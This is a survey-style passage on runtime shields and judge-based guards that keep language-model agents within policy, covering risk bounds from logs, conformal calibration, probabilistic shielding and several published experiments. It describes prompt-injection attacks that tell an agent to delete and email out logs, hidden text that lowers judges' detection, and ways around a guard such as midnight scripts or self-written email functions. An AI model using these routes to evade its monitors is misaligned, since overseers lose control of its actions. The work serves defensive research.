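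They then ran the agents with and without checks for the enforceable requirements. Without the checks, GPT-4o broke at least one of these requirements in 52% of the 50 airline tasks, and the newer GPT-5 did so in 20%. The checks reduce both figures to zero by construction. Task success rose from 36% to 48% for GPT-4o and from 68% to 70% for GPT-5, although with so few tasks both increases could be chance. On the car tasks, GPT-5's success rose from 59% to 72%, which is unlikely to be chance. Hong and colleagues attribute the higher success to the error message a blocked agent receives, which lets it try something better. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also reports that blocking can raise task success, because some forbidden calls damage records in ways the agent can't repair later.

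Sankar and colleagues go further and give a computer-checked proof that the guard's own code allows a call only if the call satisfies the formal policy. In customer-service tests with five language models, the unguarded agents executed at least 33 calls that the policy forbids. When the agents ran with the guard, it blocked 1,702 of their proposed calls. The proof does not cover whether the formal policy matches the written rules. A language model drafted the policy from those rules and people corrected the draft, so the guard enforces any errors they missed.

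### A risk bound computed from logs

Baheri and Wei address a different problem, in which a call's results are partly random and the guard can't always rule out harm. They bound the probability that an agent does something irreversible within T executed calls.

An engineer chooses a few predicates about the environment, such as "the agent may write files" or "a forbidden payment has gone through". A function φ maps the transcript h to an abstract state s = φ(h), which consists of the truth values of these predicates. Four predicates give at most 16 abstract states, however long the transcript is. The engineer also sorts tool calls into a finite number of types, one of which halts the run safely. Some abstract states count as unsafe, and a run that enters one can never leave it.

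The method then needs two assumptions. The first is that the next abstract state depends only on the current one and the type of call, which is the Markov property from the definition of an MDP. The second is that the next abstract state does not depend on which model made the call. Both assumptions restrict the environment, not the agent.

The shield assigns each state s a set D(s) of permitted call types, which always includes halting. Suppose for the moment that the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) are known. Let Vₖ(s) be the highest probability of harm that any agent behind the shield can cause within k more calls from state s. It equals 1 in unsafe states and 0 after a halt. In all other states, V₀(s) = 0 and

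Vₖ(s) = max over a ∈ D(s) of Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₖ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. This calculation is called value iteration. At each step it assumes that the agent makes the most dangerous permitted choice, so it covers careless and hostile agents too.

In practice, the probabilities are unknown and have to come from logs. For each combination of state and call type, Baheri and Wei take the first n recorded results and compute their frequencies. They fix n before looking at the logs, because an agent's earlier results influence which calls it makes later, and choosing the sample size afterwards could bias the estimate. They then form a confidence set C(s, a). It contains every probability distribution over the engineer's list of possible results whose distance from the observed frequencies is at most

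β = √((2/n) · ln((2ᵐ − 2)R/δ)).

The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. m ≥ 2 is the number of possible results, R is the number of combinations of state and call type, and δ is the accepted probability that at least one set excludes the true distribution. If the logs contain fewer than n results for a combination, its set contains every distribution over the listed results.

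The final calculation takes the worst case over these sets as well:

V̄ₖ(s) = max over a ∈ D(s) of max over q ∈ C(s, a) of Σ q(s′) V̄ₖ₋₁(s′),

with the same starting values as before. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, every agent π that stays within the shield satisfies

Vₖ^π(s) ≤ Vₖ(s) ≤ V̄ₖ(s)

for all states s and all k up to T, where Vₖ^π(s) is that agent's own probability of causing harm. If V̄_T is at most 5% in the starting state, no agent behind the shield can exceed a 5% risk in one run. The proof is by induction on k. When every confidence set contains the true probabilities, the worst distribution in a set is at least as dangerous as the true one.

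Suppose that in 40 of 4,000 logged payments (1%), the manager had withdrawn approval moments earlier, so the money went out without it. With two possible results, 96 combinations and δ = 0.05, the formula gives β ≈ 0.064. Half of this distance, 3.2 percentage points of probability, can move from the harmless result to the harmful one, so the assumed risk is 4.2% per payment. A 5% risk budget therefore allows one payment per run but not two, whose combined risk is up to 8.2%.

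### One certificate for every model

The calculation includes nothing about the language model, and its worst case covers every permitted choice the model could make. A developer can therefore replace the model without repeating the calculation, as long as the tools, permissions, predicates and definition of harm stay the same. This is useful because developers replace models every few months.

The assumption that the environment reacts to the call and not to the caller is reasonable for a file system, which deletes a file the same way whoever asks. It is less safe when the environment includes people. A more persuasive model might word its `request_approval` messages so well that the manager approves payments he would otherwise refuse. Logs from the old model would then no longer reflect the manager's behaviour, and the certificate wouldn't transfer unless the call types or predicates captured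 the difference.

The theorem also leaves open which shield to use. In the tank, one shield always permitted more than any other correct shield. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a shield can't keep the strong guarantees of both safety and permissiveness once the rule tolerates some risk. Suppose the budget is 5% and a run offers two optional actions, each with a 3% risk. A shield can permit either one alone, but an agent that takes both exceeds the budget. Baheri and Wei's software therefore starts by permitting everything and removes actions one at a time until the bound fits the budget. It prioritizes removing actions that the task rarely needs, but Baheri and Wei don't claim that the result is the best possible shield.

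*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids this choice by letting the agent decide how to allocate the remaining risk during the run. The shield provably admits exactly the safe policies of its uncertain model. But it restricts the probabilities of the agent's actions, whereas a guard for a language model usually receives only the one call the model has produced. The method also needs samples for every combination of state and action, which the paper's experiments draw from a simulator. Baheri and Wei instead use logs from ordinary operation, where many combinations never occur.

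### The file-system experiment

Baheri and Wei first tested the bound on a small grid whose true probabilities they knew. For a shield built from 12,000 logged runs, the certified upper bound on risk was 7.2%, while the true worst-case risk was 0.9%. They also drew 100 new sets of logs at each of two sample sizes and built a shield from each set. The true risk never exceeded the certified bound.

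The more realistic test used a simulated file system. The agent's task is to get confirmation and then change a file in a protected directory. Each `read` call obtains confirmation with probability one half. Four predicates record whether the agent is in the protected directory, may write, has confirmation, and has already issued a destructive call. The agent can cause harm by using `chmod`, which changes permissions, to enter the protected directory before confirmation and then writing or deleting there. It can also cause harm by deleting something elsewhere and then sending data out.

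The logs came from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never did either. A shield that treated the observed frequencies as exact therefore certified a risk of zero and forbade nothing. A hostile agent behind it caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's shield treated the unobserved calls as maximally uncertain and blocked those that could lead to harm, which were only about four of the 96 combinations of state and call type. It could work from logs without accidents only because the engineer's list of possible results included the dangerous ones.

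They then placed seven agents behind the same shield. One was the scripted agent, and the other six were three Qwen2.5 language models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each run at two temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's outputs are). Each agent completed 150 runs, 1,050 in total. In 39 of each agent's runs, the first file it read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. When the shield blocked a call, the software asked the model again, and it halted the run after four blocked calls in a row.

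Without the shield, between 0% and 84.7% of runs ended in harm, depending on the agent. With the shield, none of the 1,050 runs did. The table shows the results for five of the seven agents. All columns except the last are percentages of runs.

| Agent | Harm without shield | Harm with shield | Success without shield | Success with shield | Blocked proposals per 100 executed calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
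| Scripted | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 0.0 |
| 1.5B, temperature 0 | 70.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.0 |
| 3B, temperature 0 | 78.7 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 38.7 | 43.4 |
| 7B, temperature 0 | 20.7 | 0.0 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 6.5 |
| 7B, temperature 1 | 21.3 | 0.0 | 59.3 | 59.3 | 6.1 |

The 7B model at temperature 0 caused harm only under attack, in 31 of the 39 attacked runs. The shield blocked the injected deletion in all 39 and blocked no other action, so the model's success rate did not change.

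The shield raised the 3B model's task success from 3.3% to 38.7%. This model tended to change its permissions before it had confirmation. When the shield blocked that call and the software prompted it again, the model often went back and obtained the confirmation it had skipped. A guard that halts the run at the first forbidden call would have prevented the harm equally well, but it would have given the model no chance to recover. At temperature 0, the 1.5B model opened every run with the same forbidden call and never completed the task, even with the extra attempts.

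The theorem covers both ways of handling a block. A blocked call changes nothing in the environment, so the abstract state and the count of executed calls stay the same. The model and the retry procedure together form one agent that executes only permitted calls. Asking the model again can therefore raise the success rate without weakening the bound.

How often a second chance helps depends on the task and on the information in the refusal. In Sankar and colleagues' customer-service tests, agents later met the missing requirement and completed 5.5% of the denied actions after a bare refusal, and 9.1% when the refusal named the broken rule and included a hint.

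The file-system experiment used small Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba released in September 2024, two years before the study. Far more capable models now run real agents. This doesn't affect the theorem, which covers every possible agent, but it limits what can be learned about the premises from the 1,050 runs. In the simulation, an agent could do harm only in the two ways that the predicates describe. A capable model in a real file system might find a third, for instance by writing a harmless-looking script that another program later runs with full permissions. The shield would not detect this as harm, and a 7B model is unlikely to try it. Sankar and colleagues used newer models with up to 27 billion parameters and also saw no forbidden call go through, but their proof, too, depends on complete rules and correct records.

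### The price of an imperfect abstraction

The Markov assumption will rarely hold exactly. Suppose the office's predicates record whether an approval is on file but not how much the assistant has paid out that day. Whether the next payment breaks the daily limit then depends on earlier payments, which the abstract state leaves out.

Baheri and Wei calculate what such an omission costs. Take two transcripts that lead to the same abstract state, and compare the probabilities of the next state after the same type of call. Let η be the largest distance between them, measured as before. With high probability over the logs, the risk for any agent behind the shield is then at most

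V̄_T(s₀) + Tη/2,

where s₀ is the starting state. At each step, the unrecorded history can move at most η/2 of the probability towards harm, and T steps add up to Tη/2.

Even a small η can make the extra term large. In a run of ten calls with η = 0.01, the term is 10 × 0.01/2 = 0.05, which uses up the whole 5% budget of the file-system experiment even if the original bound is zero. An η of 0.01 arises if a manager approves 80% of requests in the morning and 79.5% in the afternoon, and no predicate records the time of day. For a run of 100 calls, the same budget would require η to be at most 0.001.

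The extra term is an upper limit, and it is zero if no sequence of permitted calls can lead to harm according to the engineer's lists of possible results. History can then change only the odds among harmless results. This is probably true of the file-system shield, since its certified risk was 0.00. Its guarantee would then depend on complete lists, as the tank's did, and hardly at all on estimated probabilities. The extra term for history dependence matters for shields that permit some risk, which are also the shields that make estimating probabilities worthwhile.

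### What the test of the Markov assumption can show

Baheri and Wei propose a statistical test to find missing predicates. For each combination of state and call type, the test checks whether the next state also depends on the state before the current one. In the file-system logs, none of the 15 combinations with enough data showed this dependence. When they removed the confirmation predicate, four of seven combinations did, so the test can catch a serious omission.

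The test can't show that the predicates are sufficient. It covers only combinations that appear in the logs and checks only one state back, so it could miss a dependence on something that happened ten calls earlier. Including more of the history requires much more data. Adding the previous action to the comparison left no combination in the grid with enough observations to test. If engineers add a predicate because the test found a problem, they need fresh logs for the certificate, since they used the old ones to design the abstraction.

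The test is also too imprecise for a small risk budget. In the file-system logs, chance alone could produce an apparent η of up to about 0.20, so the measured value of 0.08 is compatible with no dependence. But an η of 0.20 over ten calls would add 100 percentage points to the risk bound, making the bound meaningless. If this noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size, as it usually does, reducing it to 0.01 would take about 400 times as much data, or 1.6 million logged runs instead of 4,000.

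## Where the premises fail for language model agents

Even 1.6 million logged runs would only make the abstraction more accurate, and the shield proof has other premises. It also assumes that the labels are true, that the shield checks every action that could do harm, and that there is a harmless action to fall back on. An agent working as an office assistant can break each of these premises during ordinary work. Each can be repaired, but the repairs require more data, make the agent less useful or weaken the guarantee.

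Suppose the firm gives its assistant a fifth tool, `email`, together with a new rule: no email to an outsider may contain private data.

### A judge in place of true labels

Software can check the payment rules against records, but the email rule depends on what a message means. For example, the assistant might email the florist to ask for a bouquet to be delivered to an employee's home because she is recovering from surgery. The email discloses her health and address, but simple code would let it pass because it contains no account number or suspicious keyword. The firm therefore needs a judge to apply this rule.

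In Ray's model, the judge scores each proposed action, and the guard blocks the action if its score reaches a threshold θ. The guard can err by letting a violation through (a miss) or by stopping a harmless action (a false block). Lowering θ reduces misses but causes more false blocks.

Ray illustrates the trade-off with a synthetic judge. Its scores for harmless actions and for violations are normally distributed, with averages of 0 and 2.5 respectively and a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. This gives the following rates.

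| Violations missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 0.26% | 62% |

No other rule using the same information can beat these figures. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test blocks the actions with the highest likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed features given a violation divided by their probability given a harmless action. For the synthetic judge, ranking actions by this ratio is the same as ranking them by score.

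More information can improve the best possible test, but a particular judge may not use it. Ray built 123 pairs of cases that differed only in whether the instruction behind the action came from the user or from a tool's output. A judge that sees only the action has to guess which case is unauthorised. When given the context, a judge with 7 billion parameters scored the unauthorised case higher in 116 pairs. One with 3 billion did so in only 15 pairs and scored the other 108 as ties.

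### A certificate for a fallible judge

A method called conformal calibration can set the threshold so that it comes with a guarantee. It requires n past violations, which the judge scores. If the guard may miss at most a share τ of violations, the method computes

k = ⌊(n + 1)τ⌋,

which is (n + 1)τ rounded down, and sets θ to the k-th lowest of the n scores. A new violation then passes only if its score is among the k lowest of all n + 1.

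The guarantee assumes that the new violation is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning every ordering of the n + 1 examples is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1, so the probability of a miss is at most k/(n + 1), which is at most τ. This holds however bad the judge is. For a run of H steps with a total risk budget of δ, Ray sets τ = δ/H, so the risks of the steps add up to at most δ.

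The guarantee can be worthless when few violations have been recorded. If (n + 1)τ is less than 1, k is 0 and the guard has to block everything. A 5% target for a single step therefore needs at least 19 recorded violations, and a 5% budget for a ten-step run, or 0.5% per step, needs at least 199. Few firms have recorded that many violations of one rule, and invented violations may differ from those that later occur.

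Ray's main test ran into this limit. 23 judges scored 97 legitimate instructions and 35 attackers' instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Calibration used half of the data, which contained only 17 or 18 violations. At a 5% target, all 23 judges blocked everything. A perfect judge would have done the same, so the result was due to the amount of data, not the judges' quality.

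At a 10% target, k was 1, and the threshold was the lowest score of any calibration violation. A single violation that looks harmless is then enough to lower the threshold. At this target, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of legitimate instructions.

Calibrating on whole runs instead of single steps removes the division by H, but requires those runs to be exchangeable with future ones. *ConformalGuard* (2026) calibrates on legitimate examples, which are much easier to collect, but its certificate limits only false blocks, not misses.

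### When the new cases differ from the old

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) lists several ways exchangeability can fail. Developers may have picked the calibration examples by hand or updated the agent after calibration, or an attacker may have chosen inputs after seeing the calibration set. Recalibrating on fresh data deals with updates. Giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new ones can help if the mix of cases has shifted only mildly, but neither method helps against an attacker who adapts.

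Small changes in the task can cause a calibrated guard to raise false alarms. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guard based on text similarity, with a threshold that produced no false alarms on 192 calibration replies from each of two models. When legitimate requests used new templates and source formats, the guard wrongly flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from the other (35.9%).

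A guard can also break exchangeability by acting. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) studied a robot controller that replans more often when a monitoring score is high. The score should have exceeded its calibrated threshold 10% of the time. It did so 15.6% of the time when the robot replanned on a fixed schedule, and 33.3% when the score influenced the schedule. The controller had concentrated its checks on situations where the score was high. An office guard faces a similar problem if its blocks change what the assistant proposes next.

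Attackers can also target the judge directly. If the judge reads the florist's invoice for context, text hidden in it can influence both the judge and the assistant. Ray added one short text to what 11 judges read, without changing the violations. At a fixed threshold, the share of missed violations rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the judges, including from 11% to 71% for Amazon's Nova Pro. The results for the other three were inconclusive, and measured misses fell for two of them, both Claude models.

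Let η be the largest increase in the miss rate that an attacker can cause. Ray proves that the risk for a run is at most δ + Hη. Calibrating to the stricter target δ/H − η restores the original budget, but only if someone has verified a value of η below δ/H. For a ten-step run with a 5% budget, η would have to be below 0.005. The increases measured for the eight judges were at least 40 times that limit. Newer judges may well resist the text Ray used, but the certificate has to cover every text an attacker might add.

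The more reliable repair is to stop depending on the judge. Sankar and colleagues' guard, for example, denies a call if trusted records don't contain the evidence the call requires. The firm could likewise let the assistant email outsiders only with approved templates that have blanks for an invoice number and a date. Code can enforce that rule regardless of any hidden text. But the assistant could no longer answer an unusual question from a supplier.

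Keeping the judge has drawbacks too, since it can stop the agent from completing tasks. Ray placed a small judge with 3 billion parameters in front of a working agent for 949 runs under attack. Successful attacks fell from 4.7% to 0.4% of runs, but the judge blocked 78% of all proposed calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. On the benchmark's office tasks, the judge blocked 85% of calls, even though no attack on those tasks had succeeded without it.

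### Misses add up

If a guard misses each violation with probability β, and the misses are independent, then the probability that at least one of H violations gets through is

1 − (1 − β)ᴴ.

*SHIELDAGENT* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) describes a guard that found 90.1% of the rules an agent had broken. With β = 0.099 and H = 10, the formula gives a probability of 1 − 0.901¹⁰ ≈ 0.65 that at least one of ten independent violations would get through. To reduce this to 5%, the guard would have to catch 99.5% of violations.

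The 65% is an illustration, not a forecast. A guard may miss one broken rule and still block the action because of another. Misses are also unlikely to be independent, since a guard that misses a violation once will probably miss it again. Depending on how much the misses overlap, the true figure could be anywhere from 9.9% to 99%.

Despite its name, ShieldAgent is not a shield in the strict sense. A language model extracts logical rules from policy documents. When the agent proposes an action, other models and tools label the conditions in the relevant rules as true or false. Code then checks the rules against these labels, which are partly guesses, so a check can be wrong even if the logic is exact. The code combines the results using learned weights, so a broken rule counts against an action but doesn't necessarily block it.

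Chen and colleagues also ran the guard alongside a web agent on six websites. The share of completed tasks that complied with the policy rose on every site. It rose from 22.8% to 50.7% on the software platform GitLab and reached 80.5% on the best site. The agent therefore still broke the policy in a fifth to a half of the tasks it completed, which is less encouraging than the recall of 90.1%.

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write the rules. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. For example, a rule can make the guard ask the user before a transfer if the recipient is not a family member. The guard can also stop the run, execute a predefined action or ask the model to reconsider. If the condition is a lookup in correct records, such a rule can be as reliable as the office's payment limit. But another example in the paper uses a condition that detects sensitive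 information in an email, and that rule is only as reliable as the detector.

In tests with rules written by people, the guard stopped more than 90% of unsafe code runs. It also prevented every hazardous task in a household robot benchmark, while success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the robot's rules, 95.6% of the alarms were correct, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards.

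Measured rates have one advantage over a shield's proof: they include every kind of failure that occurred in the test, including wrong labels and badly written rules, while the proof assumes the labels and the rule are correct. But the proof covers untested tasks and attackers who adapt to the guard, whereas a rate measured on one benchmark may not hold on another.

Some guards combine the two. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) turn a company manual into a game much like the water tank's and compute which tool calls are safe. But at runtime, a language model translates the task and the tools' replies into the labels the game depends on. Their travel manual allows business class only for an urgent reason. If a tool's reply falsely claims such a reason and the labelling model accepts the claim, the game will permit the booking. Language models also translate the manual into formal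 rules. Anand and colleagues check this translation against example runs but acknowledge that this doesn't prove it complete.

### Actions that no list can hold

A guard can check `pay` calls against a formula, since no table can list every possible call. Anand and colleagues use a constraint solver, a program that decides whether conditions on numbers and text fields can all be true at once. The condition "amount ≤ 100 − paid today" covers every possible payment in one line, and the solver can also find an amount that satisfies it.

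Formulas are less useful when the harm lies in the wording. Suppose the assistant writes to the florist, "We would be glad to have fresh flowers every Monday from now on." The florist may reasonably take this as an order for a year's worth of bouquets. The assistant has made no payment, and every field of the `email` call is valid. Detecting the commitment requires a judge, which will sometimes be wrong.

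Harm can also come from code that runs later. If an office computer runs every script in a certain folder at midnight, the assistant can save a script there that logs in to the bank and pays the florist. The assistant never calls `pay`, so the guard has only a file save to check. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent writes its own function for sending email and so avoids the supervised email tool.

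One fix is for the guard to refuse every call whose effects it can't model. In Sankar and colleagues' tests with attacks, 13% of the calls the guard stopped were of this kind, including general shell commands. A coding assistant could hardly work under this rule. The firm could instead enforce the limit at the bank account, which every payment has to pass through, whichever program sends it. But the firm would then need a separate check for each service that can do harm, and the bank's check couldn't take the task into account.

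Finally, calls that are harmless on their own can be harmful in sequence. The assistant is allowed to read the salary list and to email the firm's outside accountant, but doing one after the other could leak the salaries. Kaptein and colleagues, whose main example is a database read followed by an external email, point out that a filter that inspects each step separately can't detect the violation.

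A shield's automaton needs only two states to remember whether the agent has opened the salary list and enforce the safety property "Send no outside email after opening the salary list". But the rule would also block harmless emails, such as a thank-you note to the florist, for the rest of the run. A more precise rule would track whether the salaries reach the email. Software such as Tether can do this for files, but it is much harder for a language model. Once the salaries are in the transcript, they can influence any sentence the model writes, including a paraphrase that contains none of the original figures.

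If one agent reads the list and another sends the email, a guard that monitors only one of them will not detect the connection. Kaptein and colleagues therefore want a single guard to track all of an organisation's agents, which makes every check depend on a shared, up-to-date record.

Sankar and colleagues' results show that a strict policy can prevent agents from completing legitimate tasks. In one set of tests, the agents had read-only permission, and the guard denied everything not explicitly permitted. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The permissions, rather than errors in the guard, probably caused most of this loss. In the telecom tests, where no legitimate task required writing, success on legitimate tasks did not change.

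### When every option does harm

Ray's enforcement theorem and most guards for language model agents rely on the assumption that blocking an action is harmless. This assumption fails when the agent has to finish something it has started.

Suppose the manager asks the assistant to move the office's fire insurance to a cheaper company and approves a premium of 900 dollars. The assistant cancels the old policy. The new company then raises its price to 950 dollars, and the guard blocks the purchase because the approval doesn't cover it. It is Friday evening, and the manager won't answer until Monday. Buying the policy would break the approval rule, but halting would leave the office uninsured for the weekend.

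A shield could have prevented this by blocking the cancellation until the new policy was in force. It would need a rule that counts being uninsured as a violation and a model in which prices can change between two calls. Every other kind of unfinished task, such as a half-completed transfer or a booking that expires, would need its own entry in the model. A shield that accounts for all of them will also block more first steps, many of which would have turned out well.

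This problem has already come up in work on shielding. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) compute the risk of each action while the agent is running. The calculation may not finish in time, so they recommend the method only where the agent has an alternative such as waiting. They also look only a fixed number of steps ahead and warn that the agent can end up in a state where every action is dangerous.

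Anand and colleagues drop the assumption that stopping is always allowed. Their guard treats ending the run as an action like any other and blocks it while a required booking is missing. It also shows the agent which call would make progress. But it can't force the model to propose that call, and a model that keeps proposing to stop will eventually reach the run's length limit.

The most common repair is to hand over to a person. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), an agent can try again after the guard rejects its call. Once the retries run out, the guard blocks the call for good and sends a person the full history. This replaces the assumption that halting is safe with the assumption that someone competent will respond in time. In the insurance example, nobody would respond before Monday. Kaptein and colleagues also doubt that people can keep up with the requests from a large number of agents,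 and they expect hurried reviewers to approve requests without looking closely.

A guard can also replace the blocked action with one meant to be useful, but the replacement may be wrong. Suppose the assistant writes an email telling the florist that her invoice will be paid on Friday, and includes the manager's private phone number. The guard blocks the email and instead sends the standard message "We are unable to process your invoice." This message contains no private data, so it complies with the rule, but it is false and may lead the florist to cancel the next delivery.

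The proof doesn't exclude such messages, because it covers only what the rule mentions. A firm could add a rule that every message must be true, but checking that would need another judge. If a language model writes the replacement, the judge has to check the guard's text as well as the assistant's. Sankar and colleagues' formally proved repairs avoid this because they change only argument values, but a proof that the changed call is permitted can't show that the user wanted it.

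### Small risks and whole runs

Suppose the bank's system occasionally executes a payment twice. Any payment of more than 50 dollars could then break the daily limit of 100 dollars. A classical shield would have to forbid all such payments, even if the fault occurred only once in a million transfers.

Probabilistic shields relax this. In the version that Könighofer and colleagues use, the software calculates for each action the probability of a violation within the next k steps, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. Let ρ(s, a) be this probability for action a in state s, and let ρ*(s) be the value for the safest action. Heck and colleagues describe a common form of the test, which permits an action if

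δ · ρ(s, a) ≤ ρ*(s),

where δ here is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take up to twice the lowest possible risk. The safest action always passes, so the agent never runs out of options. But if the safest action has no risk at all, the test permits only actions without risk, and the shield is as strict as a classical one.

Limiting the risk at each step doesn't limit the risk of the whole run. Heck and colleagues give an example with three steps that each carry a 10% risk. The agent can avoid the first two risks but not the third. In the office, the steps might be three payments on a day when the bank's system is especially unreliable. The assistant could send only the first two by a slower, safer route.

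The lowest possible risk is 10%, from the third payment alone. Taking one optional risk raises the total to 1 − 0.9² = 19%. Half of 19% is less than 10%, so a shield with δ = 0.5 permits the fast route for the first payment. The shield does not track the risk already taken, so it makes the same calculation at the second payment and permits the fast route again. The total risk is then 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%, which is too high if the firm accepts at most 20% for the day.

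Keeping a running total of the risk taken so far doesn't quite fix this, because a shield has information only about what happened, not what the agent would have done if events had gone differently. Suppose an invoice is equally likely to arrive by email or by post, and careless handling of either always leads to a wrong payment. The firm accepts a 50% risk. An assistant that is careless only with email stays within that limit, as does one that is careless only with post, but one that is careless with both always makes a wrong payment. When an invoice arrives by email, the shield can't determine which of these assistants is handling it.

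Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted safely in the other case. It never blocks an agent whose overall risk is acceptable, but it can let the total risk exceed the budget. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other case. This keeps the total risk within the budget, but in their experiments it permitted no more than a classical shield.

Their main proposal is to build the shield gradually, starting with only the safest choices permitted. The software then reviews recorded choices one at a time, each with the history that led to it, and permits a choice only if the worst-case risk of the enlarged set stays within the budget. In the invoice example, the software permits whichever careless choice appears first in the records and blocks the other. The guarantee then covers the whole run and every possible agent.

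In a simulated drone delivery with an accepted crash risk of 20%, a classical shield permitted 21% of a reckless agent's choices. A per-step shield permitted all of them, and the crash risk was 24%. The gradually built shield permitted 66%, with a crash risk of exactly 20%. A variant that starts without records and learns from run to run permitted 54%. It blocks each new risky choice the first time and can permit it only in later runs, because changing the shield during a run could break the guarantee.

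The method requires a fully known MDP and a record of the agent's history, and it may need tens of thousands of recorded choices. It works best when the same histories recur, as they often do in a grid with a few thousand states. An office assistant whose tasks differ every day would mostly encounter new histories, for which the shield permits only the safest choices. A version that ignores history needs less memory, but it was much more restrictive in many of the tests.

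Two other papers each fix a different part of the problem. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stores the remaining risk budget as part of the state, so the shield now accounts for the risk the agent has already taken. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the probabilities instead of assuming them, but its shield doesn't account for past risk and can reach a state in which it permits no action.

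Baheri and Wei's certificate covers both unknown probabilities and accumulated risk, but it holds only if the logs are accurate. Suppose 1% of the assistant's emails leak private data, and the firm uses a judge that never raises a false alarm but misses a tenth of the leaks. The logs would show a leak rate of 0.9%, and collecting more of them would make the firm more confident in that incorrect rate.

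## When the agent must be able to observe the shield

A shield enforces its rule whether or not the agent knows the shield exists, but what the agent knows about the shield can affect how well it does its job. An assistant that can't tell how much of the day's budget is left will propose payments that the shield has to block. If it learns from experience, it may also draw the wrong lessons from the blocked payments.

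### Four things an agent might observe

Suppose the assistant has spent 60 dollars today and proposes a manager-approved payment of 50 dollars to the florist. The guard blocks the payment because it would break the daily limit of 100 dollars. A developer could show the model four different things.

| What the model observes | Example |
|---|---|
| The permitted actions, before it chooses | `pay`: at most 40 dollars |
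| The fact of the override | `payment not executed` |
| The reason | `over daily limit` |
| The guard's internal state | `60 dollars spent today` |

The model can't tell from the fact of an override alone whether the problem is the approval or the spending limit. It can tell if it is given the reason, and if it also knows the limit, it can work out that more than 50 dollars have been spent, though not exactly how much. The shield's internal state gives the exact amount, which is useful only to a model that knows the limit.

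A list of permitted actions covers only the current step. In the water tank, suppose the level is 50 litres and the valve closed either one or two seconds ago. The shield permits only `close` in both cases. A second later, it will permit `open` only in the two-second case, so an agent that sees only the current list can't tell how long it has to wait. The list is easy to supply, however. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that common learning algorithms, including PPO and deep Q-learning, have versions that take the forbidden actions as an extra input.

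### Why a learner needs the shield's state

Some learning algorithms are proven to find the best policy for any finite MDP, given enough experience. Alshiekh and colleagues apply these existing proofs to shielded agents by showing that the shield and the environment together form one larger MDP, the product MDP.

A state of the product MDP is a pair (s, q), where s is the environment's state and q is the shield's state.

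1. The learner sees (s, q) and proposes an action a.
2. The shield executes an action b with probability σ(b | s, q, a). If a is safe, b is always a.
3. The environment moves to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, b).
4. The shield moves to q′ = δ(q, f(s), b), where f(s) is the label of s.

The probability of reaching (s′, q′) is therefore

P′((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = Σ σ(b | s, q, a) P(s′ | s, b),

where the sum runs over all actions b that take the shield from q to q′. Everything on the right depends only on the current pair and the proposal, so the Markov property holds. The expected reward is an average over b in the same way. The learner can treat the shield as a part of the world: in a nearly full tank, `open` is simply an action after which the valve stays closed.

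The argument holds under two conditions: the learner must see q as well as s, and σ must stay the same over time. Substitutes may still be random, with probabilities that depend on the state and the proposal. For example, a guard that replaces a forbidden payment with `request_approval` 70% of the time and with `halt` otherwise meets the second condition. A human reviewer who gets stricter every week doesn't meet it, and neither does a judge that its vendor updates during training. In both cases, the same proposal in the same state has different consequences in March and in April.

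*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* repeats this condition but also describes shields that tighten or relax their risk threshold as the agent learns. The convergence argument covers such a shield only if the threshold changes by a fixed rule and the learner can see the threshold's current value.

A learner that converges to the best policy for the product MDP may still propose forbidden actions. The shield always replaces these actions, so the learner may have no incentive to avoid overrides.

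### Shields without memory

Alshiekh and colleagues allow one exception, which applies if the rule constrains each moment separately and the latest label determines the state of the abstraction. Suppose the tank's valve could switch at any time, so that the only rule was to keep the level between 1 and 99 litres. The shield would then permit `open` up to 97 litres and `close` from 2 litres. Its decision would depend only on the current level, which the learner already sees, so the shield would need no memory and the product MDP would have the same states as the tank.

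With the three-second rule, the shield again has to remember when the valve closed. At 50 litres, it allows `open` if the valve has been closed for a minute but replaces it if the valve closed a second ago. A learner that sees only the water level therefore gets two different results from the same action at the same level.

This is consistent with Alshiekh and colleagues' remark that the learner "does not even need to know that it is shielded", because they are describing an agent that has finished learning and follows a fixed policy. Its learning no longer has to converge, and the safety proof covers any action it proposes. The remark therefore supports a conclusion about the agent's safety, but not about how well it will perform.

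One of their experiments shows that a learner, too, can sometimes do without access to the shield's state. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the agent steers a submarine and receives only images of the screen. The shield read the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers from the simulator and determined when the submarine had to surface and when it was not allowed to. It enforced both rules without changing the learner's performance. But the game displays oxygen and divers on the screen, so the learner could already see most of the information the shield used.

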